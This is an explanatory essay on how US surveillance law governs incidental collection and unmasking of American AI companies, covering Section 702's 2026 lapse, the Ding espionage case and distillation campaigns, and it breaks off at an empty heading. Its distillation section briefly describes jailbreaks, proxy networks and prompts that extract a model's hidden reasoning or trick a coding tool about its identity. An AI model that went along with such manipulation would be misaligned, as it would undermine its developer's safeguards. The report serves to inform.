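# Incidental collection and unmasking of American AI companies in foreign intelligence

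## How foreign intelligence collection works and why American companies are protected

In foreign intelligence collection, a state's agencies gather information about foreign governments, organisations and people, much of it by intercepting their communications. US law bars American agencies from targeting Americans under their main warrantless surveillance programme, and it treats most American companies as Americans for this purpose. The agencies still learn about these companies because the foreigners whose messages they collect discuss American firms, try to hire from them and sometimes break into their networks. Officials call it incidental collection when an agency lawfully acquires information to, from or about a protected American while targeting someone else. Reports based on such material usually mask the American's name by replacing it with a phrase like "a named U.S. company".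 Unmasking is the release of that name to an authorized reader who has asked for it.

Companies that build advanced AI naturally attract foreign interest, but U.S. intelligence agencies do not publish what they hold on any particular company. Most of the rules they follow are public, as are some yearly totals. Outsiders mostly have to infer from these what would happen to a piece of information about a particular AI company.

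### The agencies and their two main authorities

Three agencies matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts electronic communications. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources abroad and writes analysis for the president and other officials. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues foreign spies and hackers inside the United States. Because the FBI is also a police force, Congress has put extra limits on its use of intercepted material.

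An intelligence agency needs legal authority before it collects from a foreigner. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) names two such authorities, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333.

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch was spying on domestic groups for their politics. Under the original process, which survives as Title I of the act, the government must show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how a second, less strict process developed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration went outside FISA to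 intercept international communications with suspected terrorist links. When this became public in 2005, the administration asked the court for approval. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link a participant in a communication to al-Qaeda. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court took back that power, and officials again needed its approval for each target. They complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 of FISA in July 2008.

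Under Section 702, intelligence agencies choose individual targets within a programme that the court has approved. Each target must be a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence on an approved topic. The government then orders an American provider of email, telephone or similar services to hand over that person's communications. According to the intelligence community's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, all targeting goes through the NSA, where three trained analysts review each proposal. The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center receive only the small portion of the material relevant to their missions.

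Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs collection that falls outside FISA. Most of this collection takes place abroad, and no court approves it. Which authority applies often depends on where an agency obtains a message. If a foreign official writes from an account with an American email service, the government can compel the service to produce the message under Section 702. If the NSA intercepts the same message from a network overseas, the executive order generally applies instead of FISA.

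Public debate is nearly all about Section 702, partly because a court oversees it, it expires unless Congress renews it, and the government publishes statistics on it. But according to the booklet, only 24 percent of the NSA's reports in 2025 contained Section 702 information. The share was higher in the President's Daily Brief, where more than 60 percent of articles used Section 702 information.

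### What the surveillance court reviews

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) consists of eleven federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. Its yearly review of Section 702 begins when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications that set out the categories of foreign intelligence the agencies may seek, along with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures are meant to keep collection to foreigners abroad. Minimization procedures limit how the agencies acquire, keep, use and share information about Americans. Querying procedures limit how analysts search what the agencies have collected.

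The judges check whether all this complies with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and they consider the agencies' past compliance. They must also appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, to offer further arguments. The court either orders the government to fix the package or approves it for up to a year. After approval, the government can send providers binding orders to assist, called directives, which providers can challenge in the same court.

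Executive officials choose every target without submitting a list to a judge for approval. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. The Department of Justice reviews the record of each targeting decision. Judges also don't read intelligence reports before they go out or rule on requests to release a name. The court influences these steps through the procedures it has approved and the reports of violations that the government must send it. If the violations are serious enough, the court can narrow or end the authority, but it depends on the agencies and the Justice Department to find them.

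Under Executive Order 12333, the Attorney General, not the court, approves the agencies' rules for handling information about Americans. These rules also protect an American AI company named in a message collected from an overseas network, though no judge has reviewed them.

### Why an American AI company is a US person

The law protects "US persons", which FISA defines to include citizens, lawful permanent residents and, as ODNI quotes the statute, "a corporation which is incorporated in the United States". An unincorporated association also qualifies if a substantial number of its members are citizens or permanent residents. An AI developer incorporated in Delaware is therefore a US person in the same legal sense as a citizen.

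The law makes an exception for a corporation or association that is itself a foreign power under certain parts of the act, for instance because a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling it. This exception is narrow. A foreign state fund that buys a minority stake in an American AI company does not turn the company into a foreign power, and the company's status still depends on where it is incorporated.

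The definition also affects how to read official figures. A separate part of FISA, which deals with statistics, defines "US person" more narrowly, as individuals only. ODNI uses the broader definition throughout its report because, it says, that definition governs searches. Its totals for searches using US person terms therefore include companies as well as people.

Section 702 bars the agencies from targeting US persons, including companies with that status, anywhere in the world, and from targeting anyone inside the United States. To target an American company under FISA, the government would need an individual court order, with probable cause to believe that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress restated the ban on targeting in its 2024 renewal of Section 702 as a "sense of Congress". The Congressional Research Service points out that courts generally do not treat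 such statements as creating enforceable rights; the operative prohibition is in Section 702 itself.

The bar on targeting American companies and the definition behind it do not stop an agency from reading what a lawful foreign target says about such a company, and the government openly acknowledges that this happens. The company is then protected by limits on what the agency may do with the information.

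An AI company can also be required to supply communications under Section 702 if it is an "electronic communication service provider". That term already covered telephone carriers, email services and remote computing services. In 2024 Congress extended it to other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Google, for example, builds the Gemini models and runs one of the world's largest email services. If the government orders it to produce a foreign customer's mail, the target is the customer. Google remains a US person, but that status does not excuse it from complying.

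### An invented message and the five stages

In this hypothetical case, a manager at a foreign state's investment fund lives abroad, and the NSA has lawfully targeted the manager's email account. The manager writes to a colleague at the fund that an American AI company says its newest model now does most of the company's research engineering. The manager also names a researcher at the company and says the fund should hire them.

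Neither correspondent is American, and nobody at the AI company wrote or received the message. Yet it contains a claim about the company's technical position and a plan to recruit one of its employees. The claim is second-hand, so an agency that reads it learns what a fund manager believes the company said, and the company may have been exaggerating. The manager is, however, a direct source on the recruitment plan.

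A researcher who is a citizen or permanent resident is a US person in their own right. Many AI researchers hold temporary work visas, which do not make them US persons, but Section 702 still forbids targeting them while they are in the United States.

The official booklet divides the process into targeting, collection, query and dissemination. For following a company's name it is more useful to count five stages, because the rules change at each:

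1. Collection. The email provider hands over the manager's messages, and the AI company's name arrives inside one of them. The agency has aimed nothing at the company.
2. Retention. The message goes into a database as "unminimized" information, which means that nobody has yet determined whether it contains foreign intelligence information (a legal category with a stricter test for facts about US persons) or whether the agency may keep it on some other ground. The agencies must delete unminimized material after a set period.
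3. Searching. An analyst may come across the message by looking up the manager. The analyst may also type in the AI company's name, and that is a US person query, to which additional rules apply. Such a search gathers nothing new. It can return only what the agencies have already obtained from their foreign targets.
4. Reporting. If the analyst thinks the message matters, the agency may describe it in a report and send that to other parts of government, which the rules call dissemination. The AI company would usually appear under a generic phrase. The agency may give the name from the start if, for example, readers need it to understand the intelligence.
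5. Release of names. A reader who receives the masked report may ask which company it concerns. The agency may release the name only if the reader has established a need to know it and the release is consistent with the legal rules that govern the material.

The message can stop at any of these stages, and it may well sit unread until its deletion date. Different agencies can also handle different stages. In this case, the NSA could collect the message, an FBI analyst could find it while checking whether foreign spies are approaching American firms, and the reader asking for the name could work in a department that has no access to the database.

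### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 has technically expired. Congress has only ever enacted it for limited periods, and the 2024 renewal was due to end on 20 April 2026. That month, Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported at the end of April that the House had passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. That bill did not become law, and short-term extensions kept the programme going only into June. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported on the day of the deadline that President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that Democrats were refusing to extend the authority. Roll Call's *Fight night* (2026) confirmed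 the following Monday that the law had expired on the Friday night.

The sunset clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA on 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Title VII contained Section 702 and also Section 704, which required the government to get an individual court order before using certain intrusive methods overseas against a US person abroad. So the lapse removed a safeguard for Americans as well as a power over foreigners. Executive Order 12333 still requires the Attorney General to find probable cause in such cases, but that approval comes from within the executive branch rather than from a court.

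Collection under Section 702 continues under a transition rule in the 2008 act, which keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in force at the time of the repeal valid until it expires. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISC approved the programme for a year in March 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) dates the decision to 17 March. The government had not published the decision by early December, although senators of both parties asked for its release to inform the debate on renewal. The approval therefore lasts until 17 March 2027, and the old rules on targeting, minimization and searching apply until then. Because the court approved categories and procedures rather than a list of names, the transition rule does not appear to limit the agencies to people they were already targeting on 12 June.

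Some members of Congress doubted that this would hold. In the days before the lapse, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the theory untested in court. Senator Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, told The Washington Times (2026) that communications companies had warned Congress in 2024 they would not regard the court's approval as enough. The companies were worried about liability, since a provider that discloses customers' messages without legal authority can be sued.

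The text of the law answers most of this. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the transition rule continues the protection from liability for any directive still in effect, and the FISC can still order a provider to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. After the temporary 2007 law expired, the FISC ruled, based on similar wording, that it could still enforce a directive issued under that law. The court of review upheld the result without addressing that point. One lower-court ruling on a different statute does not settle the matter, but Himes's "untested" is somewhat too strong.

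If Congress passes no new law by March 2027, the government will generally have to return to Title I and apply for an order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. For the invented fund manager, officials would need the Attorney General's approval, a sworn statement of facts, and probable cause to believe that the manager is a foreign power or the agent of one. They might well succeed for an employee of a state fund, but they could not do this for anything like 350,000 people. Executive Order 12333 would remain in force. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to suggest drafting a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Collection under an executive order could still pick up information about American AI companies, but judges would not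 review it each year.

The attempt to renew Section 702 now centres on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version in July, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to that bill before the session ends. The timing matters because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Himes and Warner both favour renewal before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes as saying that next year would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and the programme's most persistent critic, opposes early renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems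 Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real change had never felt so close.

Critics most want a warrant requirement for searches that look for Americans' communications. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which that group and 26 others asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, where members would have little chance to debate such a change. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November to warn that delay would endanger lives. The wording of a warrant rule would matter to AI companies, because a rule that adopted FISA's definition of a US person could cover searches for a company's name as well as an individual's, while one that protected only individuals would not cover companies.

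On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defense bill and had not decided whether it would renew Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) still treated the question as open on 4 December. If neither the final defense bill nor another bill renews Section 702 this session, the new Congress will have from January until 17 March to act before the court's approval expires.

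## How foreign targets reveal information about American AI companies

The invented fund manager revealed a rumour about an American AI company's technical progress and a plan to hire one of its researchers. Real foreign targets' messages could reveal much more, including an investor's private view of a company, a job offer to one of its engineers, or files taken from its servers. The value of this material depends on how the foreigner got it and whom they were trying to impress.

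The documented episodes come from a criminal trial, AI companies' disclosures and official warnings about China. They show what foreigners have tried to get from American AI companies, but not what an intelligence agency monitoring those foreigners learned.

### What Congress heard about spying on AI labs

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a House Intelligence Committee hearing held on 21 July 2026 on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy service, would now be "looking at frontier model companies", meaning the builders of the most capable AI. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterterrorism had drawn resources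 away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the range of targets had widened, particularly to private companies. He expected AI to change how agencies detect both human spies and hackers.

These witnesses were all former officials, and according to Defense One, they offered general judgements but no new cases. Their testimony is good evidence of how experienced people see the threat but little evidence of what the agencies have collected.

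David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also testified to the committee, apparently at a later session, since his written statement mentions a power-grid disturbance of 22 July. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he groups the dangers to AI labs under hacking, disloyal insiders and large-scale copying of model outputs. He also argues that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when a young company becomes important enough for foreign spies to want its technology. Officials too often find out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Feith wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to identify such companies and understand how China is trying to acquire their technology.

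That second task requires information from the foreign side. For instance, US officials might first learn of a company from a foreign ministry's list of American start-ups worth approaching. The list would be better evidence of what the ministry wanted than of what the company had achieved.

### Investors, ministries and rival labs

Foreigners discuss American AI companies for ordinary reasons. An investment fund has to decide whether to buy shares, and a ministry preparing for trade talks needs to know how far ahead the Americans are. Engineers at a rival lab compare their model with the American ones. Many people have information to give them because, as Feith notes, the American labs' employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with contractors and cloud providers.

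These foreigners vary widely in what they know. An investor may have sat through a company's presentation and seen its accounts, but the company prepared both to attract money. A ministry official may be repeating a briefing that somebody else compiled from news articles. The rival engineer is often the best placed, having used the American model and measured its performance. But the engineer has tested only a product already on sale, and the leading labs have stronger models they have not released.

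An analyst has to trace a claim back to its origin before giving it any weight. Suppose the NSA collects messages from an investor, a ministry official and a journalist abroad, all of whom write that an American company has automated most of its research. If all three heard this from the same company executive at a conference, the claim has one source rather than three, and that executive had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

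DeepSeek's public claim about its training costs illustrates the difficulty. The Chinese AI developer put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and the figure became famous in early 2025 as apparent proof that China could build advanced AI cheaply. In September 2026, three US agencies called the figure misleading, saying it left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had extracted from American models. DeepSeek had already cautioned in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number dropped that caution.

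If a foreign official had quoted the $5.6 million figure in a private email in 2025, an intercept would have recorded the email accurately, and the official might well have believed the number. An analyst who took it as the full cost of building the model would still have been wrong. People are more likely to be sincere in private, but they are no better informed. Some targets also suspect that somebody is listening and may say things they want the listener to hear.

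### Recruitment and the Google engineer

A foreign lab that wants to hire from an American company has to record names, skills, salaries, and often why it needs each person. These records can be more reliable than gossip about the American company's technology because the foreign lab is describing its own intentions. They also show where the lab thinks it is weak. If it offers three times the normal salary for people who can keep thousands of chips working together, it probably has trouble doing so itself.

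Most such recruitment is legal, and a researcher named on a hiring list may not know about it. The best documented case involving both a job abroad and theft is that of Leon Ding, a former Google software engineer. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI while secretly setting up a Chinese business.

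The dates in the 2024 indictment show what someone watching the foreign side might have seen. Prosecutors said that Ding began copying files from Google's network to a personal cloud account in May 2022. In June the chief executive of a young Chinese technology company emailed him an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding later travelled to China to help raise money for that company, and by May 2023 he had founded his own. That November he sent a document to a group on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. The document claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip computing platform and said that his company needed only to replicate and upgrade it.

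If the NSA had lawfully targeted the chief executive abroad, it could have collected the job offer. (The next section explains why the law would treat Ding's side of the correspondence as incidental.) The offer would have shown that a Chinese company wanted to hire a Google engineer, but it would not have revealed the theft, which had begun a few weeks earlier and took place between two computer systems without the Chinese company's involvement. The WeChat document was much closer to a confession, though a founder looking for investors has good reason to overstate how much he can reproduce. It also came about six months after the copying had ended.

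According to prosecutors, Google discovered the problem itself. It learned in December 2023 that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. The public record does not show that intercepted messages played any part in the case. It does show that evidence on the foreign side can appear late. The recruiter's email arrived after the first theft, and Ding boasted to investors about a year and a half after that theft.

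### Break-ins and stolen files

An agency that watches the servers or reads the messages of a foreign state's hackers may see a list of companies to attack, the stolen passwords the hackers plan to use and, if they succeed, the files as they are stolen. A stolen file is the most direct evidence described here because the American company wrote it. An analyst reading an internal training plan, for example, does not have to rely on a foreigner's understanding of it.

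A stolen file can still be misleading, because thieves take what they can reach, which may be an abandoned plan or one team's optimistic forecast. The information also goes out of date quickly. Ding is last known to have copied files in 2023, and a description of Google's systems from that year reveals little about how it trains models now. When hackers only tell their superiors that they have broken into a lab, the claim needs checking, since people paid to break in have a motive to report success.

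Public evidence of such attacks on AI companies is mostly general. In September 2026, on the same day that the American agencies issued their warning about copying, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published a report on attacks against AI assets. Lyngaas, in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, quotes the report's finding that hackers had targeted "proprietary AI models and source code". Their motives included extortion and theft of computing power as well as espionage, so an attack on an AI company is not by itself evidence of a foreign government's involvement. Feith argues that the labs face state adversaries whose capabilities no private company can match, and he wants permanent channels for the government to share classified warnings with the labs.

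### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from an American model without breaking into the company's systems. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers and uses the pairs to train a model of its own. The new model learns to imitate the strong one, though the developer never sees the strong model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use, often through false accounts.

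American companies publicised the problem before the White House did. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries.

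On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments and agencies. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Asia Times quotes him as acknowledging that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But he was concerned that they could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could remove security features.

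Kratsios promised to share information with the AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign developers accountable. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but called the actions underwhelming. In July the White House made a more pointed accusation, that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

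On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published the fullest official account, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

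| Developer | Period | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to produce training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve software engineering, customer service dialogue and other skills |
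| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5, and also used Claude Opus |

The agencies also described how the developers got access to the models. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Others went through cloud providers, or through resellers whose systems automatically obscure who the user is. The developers got around the American companies' bans on users in certain regions through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one pathway, software switched the requests to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the developers also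 asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that its maker keeps hidden.

Some of the details that make the advisory persuasive are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, both of which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but their dates for the distillation would still be too early. Their list for Moonshot contains 18 entries, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems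 don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies assembled the lists from material they had not fully reconciled, which is a reason not to rely on any single entry.

China rejects the whole account. Its embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The American side had its own motives. The advisory appeared a few weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks that were to include AI, and Lyngaas reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to it by threatening sanctions. These motives are a reason to look for the underlying evidence, which neither government has published.

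An agency monitoring a Chinese distillation campaign could learn a rival's private assessment of American models. Engineers have to compare models to decide which to copy, and they might record that Claude was better for coding and Gemini for images, and how much their own model improved after training on each. They want to get these comparisons right because their own product depends on them, so their notes are more trustworthy than what they tell investors.

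The agencies' own advice could make that evidence unreliable, however. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make copying less useful. They also say that Chinese developers use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If the checks miss the alterations, the developers' engineers will be evaluating deliberately weakened answers. An American analyst who intercepted their notes could then conclude that the company's model was worse than it is, unless the company had told the government which accounts received the altered answers.

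### Whether the warnings rested on intercepts

The public record does not show whether the April memorandum or the September advisory drew on intercepted communications. "Information indicating" could refer to intercepts, a human source or records the AI companies handed over. In a public post quoted by MeriTalk, Kratsios used the firmer word "evidence" but named no source. The September advisory's summary of findings and its sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot cite no source except DeepSeek's technical report, in a footnote on the training cost.

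Separately from collecting foreign intelligence, the NSA helps defend American computer networks, which includes publishing advice to companies. That advice can rest entirely on what companies have found in their own systems, so the NSA's name on the advisory does not establish that the information came from foreign intelligence.

An official who knows something about an AI lab may have heard it from the lab. Much of the April memorandum, for example, could have come from the companies. The "tens of thousands" of accounts that Kratsios mentioned are consistent with the 24,000 that Anthropic had announced two months earlier. AI companies also brief the government in private. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios) reports that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee shortly after the memorandum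 appeared, and that the briefings touched on distillation. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the administration directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies.

Some of the September findings are harder to explain that way. Anthropic can see in its own records that a group of accounts is asking millions of similar questions. The agencies also describe attempts by MiniMax to trick Anthropic's Claude Code tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product, which Anthropic can see too. But it cannot see what happens to the answers once they reach China. Somebody must have inferred from Kimi K3's behavior that Moonshot used the answers to train that particular model, or obtained information from inside the company. That information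 could come from intercepts, a former employee or an engineer's careless post.

The claim about the Chinese government is even further removed from anything in a company's records. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web stresses that they did not accuse Beijing of ordering the copying. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they left a substantial chance that the government did not know. They may have based their judgment on an intercepted conversation between officials that was open to more than one reading, or they may equally have reasoned that a government which watches its technology companies closely could hardly have missed activity on this scale.

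One official figure links Section 702 to reporting on new technology, but it is easy to misread. It comes from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a sheet of statistics the FBI released in March 2026, a month before the law was due to expire. The sheet gives percentages for several subjects under the heading "702's Contribution to FBI Technical Reporting" but does not define "technical reporting." In intelligence work, the phrase usually refers to reports based on technical collection, such as intercepted messages, rather than human sources. If the FBI means it that way, the figure is the share of its technical reports on a subject that used at least some Section 702 information.

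The figure is 89 percent for emerging technology, 95 percent for cyber threats and 53 percent for China. The count presumably excludes interviews, company disclosures and reports from informants, so 89 percent is not the share of the FBI's knowledge about AI that comes from Section 702. The sheet doesn't give the number of reports, so 89 percent could represent a few dozen or thousands. "Emerging tech" may include quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI, and the bureau gives no separate figure for reports that mention an American company. These percentages also can't be compared with the 24 percent of NSA reports that contained Section 702 information in 2025, because that share covers NSA reports on every subject.

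The figure does support the narrower conclusion that the FBI's technical reports about emerging technology usually include information from the accounts of foreigners abroad. Some of those foreigners probably discuss, recruit from or attack American AI companies, since these companies hold much of what foreign competitors want. The FBI has not published how often the companies' names turn up or how often what the foreigners say about them is true.

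## What makes collection incidental

Collection is incidental when an agency lawfully acquires information to, from or about a US person while targeting someone else. It need not be small or accidental. The Defense Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities, which covers the NSA, treats information about a US person as incidentally collected if the agency did not deliberately seek it, whether or not the agency expected to get it.

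An analyst who targets the invented fund manager can predict that American AI companies will come up, because the manager's job is to invest in such companies. The collection of what the manager writes about them is still incidental.

### Mistakes and pretexts

Collection is inadvertent when an agency mistakenly collects communications it was not entitled to collect. Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Toronto who it believes is Canadian, but who turns out to be a U.S. permanent resident. Section 702 did not allow the agency to target this person, so it was not entitled to anything in the mailbox, including messages that mention no other American. Collection is also inadvertent when an analyst mistypes an email address or believes a target is in Seoul when they are in Seattle.

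Such errors seem to make up a small proportion of targeting decisions. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog agency within the executive branch, described a Justice Department review of one year of NSA targeting decisions. In 0.4 percent of them, the account or number had a user who was a US person or was in the United States. The figure is old, but the same rate today would mean roughly 1,400 errors among 350,000 decisions.

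Section 702 forbids reverse targeting, which means targeting someone abroad as a pretext when the purpose is "to target a particular, known person reasonably believed to be in the United States". FISA's definition of "person" includes corporations, so the NSA may not target a foreign customer of a San Francisco AI company in order to read the company's replies. The ban also protects the company's foreign researchers in San Francisco.

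Incidental collection and reverse targeting can produce the same messages from the same mailbox. They differ only in the agency's purpose, so reverse targeting is much harder to detect than collection from a wrong address.

### Messages from a company and messages about it

The NSA's minimization procedures distinguish communications "of" a US person from communications "concerning" one. A communication is "of" a US person who is a party to it. It is "concerning" a US person if the parties discuss or mention that person, unless it reveals only publicly available information about them. If an AI company's sales director emails a foreign ministry on the company's behalf, the email is a communication of the company. The fund manager's message to a colleague only concerns the company, and it would not count as concerning the company if the manager had just forwarded its latest press release.

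For example, a Chinese chief executive sent a job offer to Leon Ding, the Google engineer later convicted of espionage. Had the NSA targeted the executive, it would have collected Ding's replies because he was writing to a target. Prosecutors described Ding as a Chinese national living in California. If he had permanent residence, his replies were communications of a US person and their collection would have been incidental. Otherwise, the rules for US persons would not have covered him. Google was not a party in either case, since Ding was not writing for his employer.

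Public descriptions of incidental collection often leave out the second category. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a critical analysis from July 2026, refers to the communications of Americans "who are in contact with" foreign targets. That description excludes the fund manager's message, although messages of that kind may reveal more about a company, since people often discuss a company more frankly when they aren't talking to it.

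A company's name cannot itself trigger collection under Section 702. The NSA used to collect some messages that merely contained a target's email address or similar identifier, a practice known as "abouts" collection. It stopped in 2017, and Congress removed its authority to resume in 2024. The agency now collects a message because a target sent or received it.

Stolen files fit these definitions awkwardly. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, Apple lists photos, email and device backups stored in the cloud among what a FISA order can require. Collection from a hacker's cloud account could therefore include a training plan stolen from an AI company, even if the hacker never sent it to anyone. The plan concerns the company, which wrote it but never communicated with the hacker. A stolen email between two of the company's engineers is harder to classify,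 because both were parties to the message. Either way, collecting the email would be incidental, provided the hacker was a lawful target.

### How an agency chooses a target

Before applying any legal test, the agency must decide that targeting the person would meet a need in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the government's ranked list of what it wants to know. The president and the national security adviser set the list's main priorities with advice from the cabinet. The list does not give the agency legal power to collect, so the agency also applies the Section 702 test separately to each "selector", meaning an email address, telephone number or similar identifier.

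An analyst first has to conclude that the selector's user is not a US person. For the fund manager, a foreign passport and a career at a foreign state's fund would be good evidence, but the analyst would have to check whether a period of study in California had led to permanent residence.

The analyst must also reasonably believe that the manager is outside the United States. This belief can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. But the Oversight Board explained in 2014 that when the evidence conflicts, an analyst cannot just choose the more likely answer. The NSA has to resolve the conflict before it starts collecting, and it must stop if the manager later flies to San Francisco.

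Finally, the government must expect the selector to yield foreign intelligence on a subject in one of the court-approved certifications. The manager need not be a spy or suspected of anything. ODNI says the agency must write down a factual explanation for each of these judgements. "Advises the finance ministry on which foreign AI companies to buy into" would be a much better explanation than "works in AI", because it identifies the information the agency expects and the government it concerns.

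### The approved subjects

ODNI's report for 2025 acknowledges four certification subjects:

- foreign governments and related entities
- counterterrorism
- the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction
- counternarcotics.

The last is new. In February 2025 the surveillance court rejected the government's first application for it because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about US persons. The court approved an amended version in April.

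The list does not include artificial intelligence, economic competition or hacking. It may be incomplete, because ODNI says only that the approved subjects "include" these four, and the government has not published the court's March 2026 decision. Based on the public record, though, an agency that wants to target someone who knows about AI has to show that the person is likely to have information on one of the four subjects.

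Foreign governments are by far the subject most likely to apply. The fund manager works for a state fund and probably knows what the state plans to buy. The case of an engineer at a private Chinese AI developer is less clear, because a company isn't part of the government merely because it is Chinese. The analyst would need some reason to expect information about the government, such as the engineer's work on a military contract. The other subjects would apply more rarely, for instance if a weapons programme or a drug cartel were using an American model.

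Certifications limit whom the agencies may target more than they limit what the agencies receive. Once the NSA has lawfully selected the manager's email account, the provider hands over messages without sorting them by subject, so the NSA gets gossip about an American company's research along with messages about state investments.

### Three hard cases

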